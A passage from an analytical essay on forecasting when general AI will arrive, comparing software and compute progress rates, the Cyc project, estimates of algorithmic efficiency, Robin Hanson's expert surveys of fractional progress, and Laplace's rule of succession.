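| Chip speed for the same price | Moore's law | about 1.5 years |
| Speed of one planning problem, from algorithms alone | US President's Council, 1988–2003 | about 1 year |
| Speed of some mixed integer programs | Grace | about 1 year |
| Programmer productivity | estimates by Jones and Kurzweil | about 6 years |
| Speed of scientific programs, from compilers | Scott | about 15 years |
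| Speed of ordinary programs, from compilers | Scott | about 26 years |
| Speed of hand-tuned graphics code, from compilers | *On Proebsting's Law* | about 50 years |

The fastest rate in the table is about fifty times the slowest, and half of Sherry and Thompson's families hardly improved. Software therefore has no single rate of progress for a forecaster to extrapolate. The table omits program quality because nobody in this debate offered a measurement of it. Lanier's recollection of crashes and delays is probably accurate, and so is Kurzweil's of how little the old programs could do.

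Step 1 is therefore true of compilers and many individual algorithms. It is true of programmers' productivity only in comparison with chips. It is false of some important algorithms, which improved as fast as chips or faster.

High-level languages make programmers more productive, but they often make programs slower, and developers accept the slowdown because fast chips are cheap. Some of the bloat that Lanier complained about came from this tradeoff, so counting it as proof that software stagnated ignores the gain in productivity.

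The relevant part of the record depends on how people build general AI. If they had to write it by hand, as a huge program in which every rule must fit with every other, they would face the difficulties Brooks and Lanier described, and a long wait would be a reasonable guess. If they build it by training neural networks, the relevant quantity is how much capability a given amount of compute can produce. Researchers have measured that directly, and it has improved much faster than compilers or programmers did.

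## How much of AI progress comes from software

Step 2 is the claim that general AI cannot arrive until people write the right software. The sceptic's best evidence is the record of one team that spent about forty years trying to write much of that software by hand.

### Forty years of Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give a computer common sense. His team wrote everyday facts as statements in formal logic, and a program called an inference engine combined them to reach conclusions. For example, a system with the rules "rain wets paper left outdoors" and "wet paper tears easily" can infer that a letter left in the rain will tear easily.

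Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. He thinks Lenat at first expected the main problem to be finding the right inferences, but entering the knowledge took most of the time. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that the team had spent 100 person-years and written about a million rules by hand. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the totals after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

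If the two counts are comparable, the team added about 10,000 rules per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 per person-year afterwards. That is a gain of 50% in nearly three decades, much slower than even pessimistic estimates of growth in programmers' productivity. But the number of rules is a poor measure of knowledge. A system that knows how biologists classify 10,000 groups of living things could hold tens of millions of rules like "no mouse is a moose", or a single rule that two groups never overlap unless one contains the other.

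Cyc did find some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor would type a request, for example for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and Cyc would find them and show its reasoning. Even this project required adding medical knowledge to Cyc and building a new interface.

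Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and may never do so, and that there is still no evidence of its general intelligence. Liu also complains that Cycorp, the company behind it, was secretive, so outsiders can't be sure exactly how much Cyc could do. But the project had a clear plan and four decades to carry it out. If general AI had to be written this way, the sceptic would probably be right that it is decades away.

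### Training instead of writing rules

Engineers at the companies that build today's leading AI systems write a training program instead of writing down the system's knowledge as rules. The program is short compared with everything the finished system can do. It gives a neural network some text and has it predict the next word. It compares the prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make a better prediction more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. The network can pick up facts that nobody entered, such as that wet paper tears, because they help it predict some sentences better.

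*nanochat*, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a network this way in three hours for $73, and the resulting model matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. It could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, so it was nowhere near general AI, but companies made its successors far more capable largely by using more data and compute.

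The AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have repeatedly outperformed other approaches in the long run, and by a large margin. Researchers tend to build their own knowledge into a system because the compute available to them hardly changes during a typical project. Over a slightly longer time, compute becomes much cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes the hand-built one. Cyc is a good example of the hand-built approach he warned against.

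One objection is that human knowledge still goes into AI, but in different ways. People choose and clean the training data, and pay experts to write examples of good work. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter by the researcher Anson Ho. Someone also had to invent a kind of network that could make good use of so much compute.

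As the objection says, people still contribute a lot. But the strong reading of step 2, on which hardware can't replace good programs, still fails. Lenat's team had to write out the rules themselves, while an expert who writes a worked example for a network does not have to state every rule behind it, and the network can apply what it learns to cases she never considered.

### Effective compute

To separate the contributions of hardware and software, researchers use a quantity called *effective compute*:

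effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of calculations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which the current method reduces the compute needed to match the performance of a fixed older method. If a new method needs a third as much compute, a training run of 100 units achieves what would have taken 300 with the older method.

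Suppose physical compute grows fourfold each year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 12-fold a year. After five years, physical compute has grown 4⁵ = 1,024-fold and efficiency 3⁵ = 243-fold, so effective compute has grown about 250,000-fold. This is about 18 doublings, ten from more compute and about eight from better software.

Performance on many tests has tended to rise by a fairly steady amount each time compute grows tenfold. A 250,000-fold increase is between five and six tenfold steps, so it does not make the system 250,000 times as capable.

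Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they usually estimate how much improvement extra compute would have produced and attribute the rest to algorithms. That remainder therefore includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, by subtracting the growth they can explain by increases in workers and machines.

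### Estimates from past models

Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), used the simplest method. They measured the least compute that later networks needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 that amount had fallen 44-fold, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Chips that double in performance every two years would have improved only about 11-fold over the same seven years. Algorithms had clearly outpaced hardware, whereas in the older fields that Grace studied they had generally contributed no more than hardware did.

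In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues collected data on hundreds of language models and fitted a statistical formula relating performance to model size, training data and date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, which amounts to a roughly 22,000-fold reduction in about a decade.

With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly gain is very wide, from 1.5 to 64 times. Ho has also pointed out that his formula assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower.

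Small samples can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that one comparison would imply that software becomes 5¹² (about 240 million) times more efficient each year.

Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one score, suggests a gain of about sixfold a year. Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold. The methods he relied on share many weaknesses, so their rough agreement only modestly supports a rate of several times a year.

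### The gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead of relying on past models. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Their gains also overlapped. All the improvements together made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

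Their largest gain came from the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers introduced it in 2017 to replace an earlier type called the LSTM. Its advantage grows with the size of the training run. The Transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM for a run of 10¹⁵ calculations, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute.

Until 2022, developers made their networks too big for the amount of text they trained them on. Shifting the balance towards more text saved compute, and this correction also matters more in larger runs.

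Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute that notable models used in 2023. They estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012, the product of 352 from the Transformer, 3.7 from the better balance and 2.6 from everything else. Counted in doublings, the Transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the gain. For small training runs, the total gain over a decade might be only about 20 times, less than the 32-fold gain from chips that double in performance every two years.

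This means the usual estimates can show rapid algorithmic progress where there has been none. Suppose a company trains the same Transformer design with more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two widens with scale. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, its efficiency would not grow at all.

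However, the experiments were tiny. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ calculations, and the conclusions about the largest models of 2023 depend on extrapolating the trends about 100,000-fold. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, so something is missing or one of the figures is wrong. The finding that Transformers benefit more from scale is probably sound, but the exact share of 88% is much less reliable.

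### Better data and longer reasoning

Data may explain part of the difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of public training methods and text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested the models on fairly easy questions. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, while switching to the 2025 method made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both gave about a 15-fold gain, far less than the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

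They warn that carefully selecting text may help small models more than large ones. Their experiment also doesn't capture how the newer methods let companies train huge models without training breaking down, which may be the methods' main value.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post, tries to account for the roughly 600-fold fall in cost between GPT-2 and *nanochat*. Its author's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. The author says they have no experience of training language models, but the split fits Patel and Han's finding that data mattered more than method.

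Converting the estimates to yearly rates shows how far apart they are:

| Estimate | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2012–2023 | about 3 times (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extended to large scale | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
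| Epoch AI, combined score | recent leading models | about 6 times |

The experimental estimates are lower partly because they leave out most of what companies do after a model has learned to predict text. Since 2024, companies have also trained models to reason at length. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says that, on some tests, this improved models as much as the Transformer did. Neither experiment measured this improvement. A gain of two to ten times a year therefore seems reasonable for recent years, and even a twofold gain is much faster than the improvement in compilers or programmers' productivity.

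### The falling price of a given score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the price of using a finished model, which is easier to observe. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

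Prices fell by a factor of 7–10 a year for games and 16–19 for mathematics. The decline also slowed with time, from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance was first reached to less than fivefold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability only until competitors catch up, in which case the early drop partly reflects shrinking profit margins.

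Better hardware also explains some of the fall in cost. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and other colleagues looked only at freely downloadable models, removed the effect of cheaper chips, and attributed about a threefold gain each year to algorithms. Much of that gain may come from distillation, in which a company trains a small, cheap model on the output of a large one.

Making an existing ability cheaper is different from creating a new one, so the 13-fold figure is of little help in predicting, for example, when AI will be able to learn on the job. But it does suggest that once any model can do a task, cost won't deter employers for long.

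### If compute stops growing so fast

Software's dependence on scale is a better argument than Cyc for the view that general AI is decades away. If many software gains come from running known methods with more compute, a compute shortage would slow both hardware and software progress.

The amount of compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, while the compute that a dollar buys has grown by only about 30% a year. Most of the growth has therefore come from spending more money, and not from the falling cost of computation that Sutton emphasised. Suppose that spending stopped growing and compute rose only 1.3-fold a year. There are two extreme cases:

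- If software still improved threefold a year by itself, effective compute would grow 3.9-fold a year, or about 900-fold in five years.
- If all the software gain came from growing compute, it would shrink to about 1.2-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow only about tenfold in five years.

If compute had kept growing fourfold a year, the increase would have been 250,000-fold. Five years of progress at that rate would take about nine years in the first case and 26 in the second. A forecaster who expected general AI in the early 2030s could end up with a date in the 2050s without assuming that people had become worse at writing software.

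The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. Capabilities improved in the year before Ho's newsletter without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if software depends entirely on scale. But researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work in large models, because some that look good in small experiments fail at full size and others show their value only at full size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the available compute. In that model, the gains from even a sudden leap in algorithms from automated AI research would be limited until companies had more compute.

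Money is the clearest limit on growth in compute. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, annual spending of about $40 billion would reach $640 billion in two years and $10 trillion in four, roughly a third of annual US GDP. Spending growth almost certainly has to slow before then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front.

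Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply and AI compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would take up an ever larger share of the chips. But supply is still rising quickly. The computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

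Forecasters disagree about when the limits will matter. In *AI in 2030*, a report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined compute, power and data and judged that companies could probably overcome each bottleneck until 2030. A forum user who shared Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* expects a slowdown between 2028 and 2031, when companies run out of data and have to build new chip factories. Globaia reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the 12 months after its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. But METR had changed its mind about those bottlenecks several times and could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

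A slowdown around 2030 is plausible, but companies have time to make a lot of progress before then. Two more years of 12-fold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 144. Whether the slowdown then delays general AI by decades depends on how much progress is still needed when it begins.

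## Extrapolating from the share of the distance covered

Forecasting when AI will reach human ability requires knowing how fast it is improving and how far it has to go. Hanson's method estimates both at once by asking people who have spent decades in one part of AI what share of the distance to human ability that part has covered.

Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI and compared the field with how he remembered it. He was most impressed by a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true of the video and 7.9% as describing something important in it. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem. He guessed that the areas he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without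 noticeably speeding up, and a few veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

Until 2017 he kept asking the question of experts he met at conferences and talks. He wanted them to judge their field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can pick a topic that went well and call it a field.

### From a share to a date

If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps going at the same pace, the whole journey takes 20 / *f* years. Twenty of those have already passed, so

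years left = 20 × (1 − *f*) / *f*

A share of 5% gives 20 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 380 years, and a share of 10% gives 180. The table applies the formula to the answers Hanson collected from named experts.

| Expert and year | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | analogical reasoning | 5% | steady | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | knowledge representation | 10% | steady | 180 |
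| Wendy Hall, 2013 | computer-assisted training | under 1% | not given | over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | natural language processing | 20% | not given | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | constraint satisfaction | already past human level | not given | none |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | robotic grasping | under 1% | speeding up | over 1,980 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | early stages of human vision | 5% | slowing | 380 |
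| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | constraint reasoning | 10% | slowing | 180 |
| Margaret Boden, 2015 | none in particular | 5% | not given | 380 |
| David Kelley, 2015 | big data analysis | 5% | speeding up | 380 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | language | 10% | speeding up | 180 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | robotics | 5% | speeding up | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |

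Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, such as a school timetable without clashes. Kautz agreed with Faltings that computers had matched people at it twenty years earlier. The AI researcher Peter Norvig, whose answer does not fit in the table, said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while answering deeper questions still had far to go.

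Hanson used these answers in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), about a future economy run by "ems", software copies of particular human brains. The book's premise is that ems will arrive before ordinary AI. He argued that, at past rates, half of AI's subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human ability, and that a broadly capable AI would probably take even longer because it would need human ability in most subfields.

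### The same method with different people

AI Impacts applied the formula to a larger group, the machine learning researchers who answered its 2016 survey. They reported how long they had worked in their area and what share of the distance it had covered in that time, so each person's own years in the area replace the 20 in the formula. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives these medians, counted from 2020:

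| Who answered | Median years to human level | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the area | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, judging machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| 2016 survey, judging a narrower subfield | 44 | 2064 |

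The 372 years is what a single answer of 5% in 2012 produces: 380 years, less the eight that had passed by 2020.

When Hanson saw the gap between 372 and 36, he suggested looking only at people with at least twenty years in their field, as he had done. That raised the 2016 figure to 142, so experience explains part of the difference. But only eight respondents had been in their field that long, too few to support a precise date.

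The extrapolated date depends heavily on the researcher's experience. A researcher with five years in her area who says it has covered 15% of the distance in that time gets a date 24 years after 2020, the same as the newcomers' median. A veteran who says his area covered 12% in twenty years gets a date about 142 years after 2020. The newcomer therefore reports more progress in five years than the veteran does in twenty. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, or that newcomers may overrate what they have seen. The first explanation seems more likely, since 67% of the respondents said their area had sped up. If so, the veterans' answers include many slow years, and the formula projects that slow progress into the future.

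Hanson's group also included people working in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named as their area. If general AI needs subfields that machine learning researchers tend to leave out, 36 years is too short. Hanson's group was also not a random sample. In a 2016 review of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser described it as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress".

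In the larger survey, people who judged machine learning as a whole gave answers that imply an earlier date than those who judged one part of it. This is odd, because the whole field presumably would not match people before its parts did. The two groups were different people, but the result suggests that they had no common idea of how far there was to go in total. The 36-year median matches the date from the survey's direct question about human-level AI, but both are rough guesses by the same people, so the agreement is a weak check.

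### Judging a distance in advance

Nobody has a way to measure progress in analogical reasoning, so an expert who says 5% is giving a rounded impression. The formula is extremely sensitive to that number when the share is small. An answer of 3% gives 647 years and an answer of 8% gives 230, although the two experts might hardly notice that they disagreed.

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson recalls that in 1983, as a graduate student in physics, he read about dramatic new AI demonstrations, decided that machines must be close to outthinking people, and left for Silicon Valley. He was wrong, and he has seen similar demonstrations raise similar hopes in every decade since. He concludes that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain".

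He means this as a warning to optimists, but it also applies to his own experts. He would probably answer that they are the least likely to be fooled. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said newcomers see a program win at Go and think general AI is close, whereas veterans can list the assumptions that made the problem easier.

That is a good reason to prefer veterans' judgment about what existing methods can't do, but a weaker one once somebody invents a new method. A person who has spent twenty years on a problem knows the obstacles to the methods people have tried, but may not know how many of them a different method would avoid.

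Even the estimate of 380 years could be too low, because researchers tend to solve the easier parts of a problem first. The last tenth of the distance may therefore take much longer than the first.

### When effort grows

Hanson's formula assumes a constant pace, which can be badly wrong when the pace increases. An investment of $1 growing at 10% a year takes about 217 years to reach $1 billion, but only 24 more to reach $10 billion. At $1 billion, it has covered 10% of the distance to $10 billion, so a linear extrapolation would predict almost 2,000 more years.

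AI research has had that kind of history. Muehlhauser noted that the field received very little investment for most of its existence. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought that industry had probably put more into AI in five years than governments had since the field began.

Suppose that progress follows the total effort people have put in so far, and that effort grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously from the start of the twenty-year window. If effort starts at 1 unit a year, the total after *t* years is

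total effort = (e^(0.1*t*) − 1) / 0.1

After 20 years the total is 63.9 units. If that covered 5% of the distance, covering all of it takes 20 times as much, or about 1,278 units. The total reaches 1,278 when *t* is 48.6, about 29 years after the expert gives her answer. Hanson's formula gives 380 years for the same 5%.

Other growth rates give the following waits, in years:

| Growth in effort per year | If 1% covered | If 5% covered | If 10% covered |
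|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,980 | 380 | 180 |
| 2% | 176 | 99 | 69 |
| 5% | 83 | 51 | 38 |
| 10% | 45 | 29 | 22 |
| 20% | 23 | 15 | 11 |

Growth also makes the experts' exact percentages much less important. Answers of 1% and 5% give dates 1,600 years apart with no growth, but 16 years apart with 10% growth. In the second case, the growth rate matters more than the experts' answers.

Under the growing-effort model, if effort grew by 10% a year, the second decade would have brought 2.7 times as much progress as the first. Mitchell, Shanahan and Hanson all saw no noticeable acceleration, which is the best evidence for Hanson's straight line. It is hard to believe that they all missed a change that large. So in their fields, up to 2012, it seems that either the model was wrong or each new step became harder about as quickly as effort increased.

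The later answers are different. The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one expert who had seen acceleration, but the table below it now lists four. Kelley said in 2015 that the acceleration had come in the previous two or three years, and Kautz and Legault said in 2016 that it had come in the previous five. That places it around 2011 to 2013, when neural networks were starting to win at image recognition. Hanson's survey recorded this acceleration, but his formula averages it out over twenty years.

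### The compute a straight line requires

Suppose the early respondents were right and progress was steady. The compute available to them also grew over the same period. In the decades before the survey, the price of a calculation fell tenfold about every 7.7 years, and the world economy grew by about 3.5% a year. If spending on AI only kept up with the economy, researchers in 2012 could use nearly 800 times as much compute as in 1992. By Mitchell's estimate, the field covered one-twentieth of the distance while compute grew by that much.

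A forecast that progress will continue as before for another 372 years therefore assumes that compute will keep growing too. Falling prices would multiply the compute a dollar buys by about 10⁴⁸, and economic growth would multiply spending by more than 10⁵, so total compute would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵³. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ calculations in 2020, so the largest training run in 2392 would take more than 10⁷⁶.

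All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could not have powered this much computation, because physics sets a minimum energy for each irreversible step. Evolution must also have used vastly less to produce human brains, so human-level intelligence can't require this much.

One explanation for the experts' answers is that the last few increases in compute count for far more than the first ones. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution needed to produce people, and their brains are well over a tenth the size of ours. Yet few researchers would say that a machine with the mind of a chimpanzee was 90% of the way to human ability. If people judge distance this way, their estimates of the share covered will stay low for a long time and then rise quickly.

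Hanson has suggested that researchers may have plenty of ideas for better algorithms and need faster hardware to explore them. That makes it hard for him to defend the 372 years by arguing that nobody would know how to build general AI even with unlimited compute. He also measures the remaining distance in doublings of the world economy, not in calendar years. He counts three centuries at today's growth rate as twenty doublings. If ems arrived halfway and made the economy double every month, the ten remaining doublings would take ten months.

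A more promising reply is that compute will stop growing long before it reaches 10⁷⁶. It surely will, but then nobody can expect progress to continue at the pace it had while compute was growing. The absurdity of that figure refutes the claim that current trends point to 2392, but it leaves open whether the real date is earlier or later.

The forecast should be shorter even if every doubling of compute brings the same small step forward. A factor of 800 is between nine and ten doublings. If those covered 5% of the distance, the other 95% would take about 183 more. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a finding by Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, 183 doublings would take about 107 years instead of 380. Capacity couldn't keep growing that fast for a century, so this is no more a real forecast than Hanson's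 is, but it shows how much of the 380 years comes from using the growth rate of an earlier era.

The shorter dates from the 2016 survey have the same fault to a lesser degree. Spending on the largest models grew very fast in the years before that survey, and it can't keep growing at that rate for three decades. If progress depended on that growth, 36 years could be too short an estimate.

### Subfields that move together

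AI Impacts got one date from many subfields by assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson reasons similarly in *The Age of Em*. Both treat AI as a set of separate projects, each progressing at its own rate.

That was a fair description of AI in 1992, when a program for translating text had little in common with one for solving analogies. It doesn't fit language models well, because a single network translates, answers questions, writes programs and solves analogies. An advance in the method improves all of these at once, so a subfield that had barely progressed for twenty years can catch up without anyone working on it specifically.

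Mitchell, for example, studied analogies with puzzles about strings of letters: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Roughly ten years after she gave her answer, a critic of Hanson's method picked ten such puzzles at random and gave them to an OpenAI language model that hadn't been built for the purpose. It solved nine. In the one it missed, *a* changes to *ab* and the model had to say what *z* changes to. It answered *zb*, and the intended answer was probably *zy*. At the pace her answer implied, the field should have covered about another 2.5% of the distance by then. Letter puzzles are a small part of analogical reasoning, so the result does not mean the whole field had reached human level, but it suggests much more progress than 2.5%.

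The critic also went through the other early answers. Cardie's 20% for language implies human-level performance in 2093. By about 2023 it had become difficult to specify a language task that people did better than the best models, and the models have improved a great deal since. Meese's 5% for vision is harder to score, because he researches how human vision works and may have meant scientists' understanding of it rather than machine vision. The critic did not know how to measure progress in knowledge representation or computer-assisted training.

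The critic was too generous about robots when he thought that grasping might already be roughly at human level in simulation. Real objects have proved much harder, and even GPT-6.2 Astra failed with them more often than it succeeded. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The Robotics Bottleneck*, thinks it plausible that the deployment of humanoid robots is in its "very early days". Dollar's figure of under 1% in twenty years now looks much too low, but he was right that his field was far behind the others.

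Since minimally competent general AI only has to do non-physical tasks, a forecaster could leave out the two robotics answers. Doing so hardly changes the middle of Hanson's list, because so many other experts also said 5%. It matters more that nobody on the list worked on learning continually on the job, which is probably the largest remaining weakness of AI systems in 2026. AI Impacts warned that some subfields important to general AI might not exist yet.

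### Hanson's replies and his own date

Hanson knows that AI researchers usually give much earlier dates when asked directly, often forty or fifty years away. In the interview with AI Impacts, he used construal-level theory to explain why he trusts their estimates of the share covered more. According to this psychological theory, people are overconfident in simple theories and neglect messy details when they think about something distant and abstract, but they see the difficulties when they think about something close. Most people would say they expect a happy marriage, for example, but are less sure that this week with their partner will go well. By the same reasoning, researchers would be overconfident about "AI" in general but see the difficulties in the problems they work on themselves.

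This could well explain why people give inconsistent answers, but it does not show that the gloomier answer is the accurate one. Someone focused on this week's arguments may underestimate their marriage, and a researcher focused on her own unsolved problems may miss progress in other labs.

Hanson also said that his method works only as long as researchers remain in a similar regime, with similar problems, tools, people and incentives, because past experience is otherwise not relevant. In 2019 he saw no sign of a change. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a jump, but said that computing had produced jumps of that size for seventy years.

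By Hanson's own test, the regime has now changed. The tools and incentives are different, with companies spending billions of dollars on single projects. Hanson distrusts such claims because people in earlier booms could also have pointed to new tools and new money. The better evidence is that machines have since made rapid progress in subfields that his experts named in advance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds that nearly every group of forecasters, Todd included, expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months.

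Hanson never relied entirely on the formula. In the early 2020s, when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, he gave a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI, more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 that AI Impacts calculated from his survey. His forecast also covers ems, which he thought were slightly more likely than language models to get there first. He was very uncertain about the date, but was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive in the next thirty years, and offered to bet on it.

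His argument for 2150 was mainly economic. The world spends far more on human workers than on machines, far more on machines than on computers, and far more on computers than on AI. AI's share of this spending had long been tiny and had risen very slowly, and he thought people should worry about AI displacing them once that share was high.

This is a better measure than an expert's impression of distance, because anyone can look it up and track it over time. It is still low. Even Anthropic's spending on compute is less than a thousandth of the world economy. But that spending is growing fourfold a year, and Hanson's argument depends on slow growth as well as a low level.

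## Estimating from the years without success

AI became a research field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College, and building general AI has been one of its central aims since then. Seventy years later, nobody has clearly done it. A forecaster can estimate the probability of success from those seventy years without asking anyone what share of the distance to general AI the field has covered. This avoids the guesses that Hanson's method depends on, but it also ignores everything AI can already do.

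### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning applies to a run of failures. We can treat each year of AI research as a *trial*, which either produces general AI or doesn't. Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

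The chance of success after *n* failures then follows in three steps:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 and call it *p*. Draw another random number for each trial, and count the trial as a success if its number is below *p*. Each trial then succeeds with probability *p*, as Laplace assumed.
2. All *n* trials fail only if *p* is the smallest of the *n* + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of this is 1 / (*n* + 1). In the same way, the chance that *n* + 1 trials all fail is 1 / (*n* + 2).
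3. If *n* trials have already failed, the chance that the next one fails too is the second figure divided by the first, or (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The chance that it succeeds is what remains, 1 / (*n* + 2).

After 70 years without success, the chance of general AI in 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%. For a longer period, the forecaster multiplies the yearly chances of failure. Over ten years, the product is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81, or 87.7%. So the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 is about 12%. It reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097.

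The rule is roughly the everyday guess that something that has lasted *n* years will last about *n* more. The guess can be badly wrong early on. Someone who applied it to a month-old building would expect it to stand for only another month.

Laplace's rule also goes wrong for the first years of AI. In 1956, with *n* = 0, it gave a 50% chance of general AI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure depends on the length of a trial, and is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. After 70 years of failures the length hardly matters, because all three versions give 12–13% for the next ten years. But the rule is still too optimistic, because it started from an unreasonably high chance.

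### A lower starting chance

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, fixed this by letting the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. Call it 1/*a*. After *n* failed trials, the next one succeeds with probability

1 / (*a* + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *a* = 2. The chance of no success in the next *k* years is again a product in which nearly everything cancels:

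(*a* + *n* − 1) / (*a* + *n*) × (*a* + *n*) / (*a* + *n* + 1) × … = (*a* + *n* − 1) / (*a* + *n* + *k* − 1)

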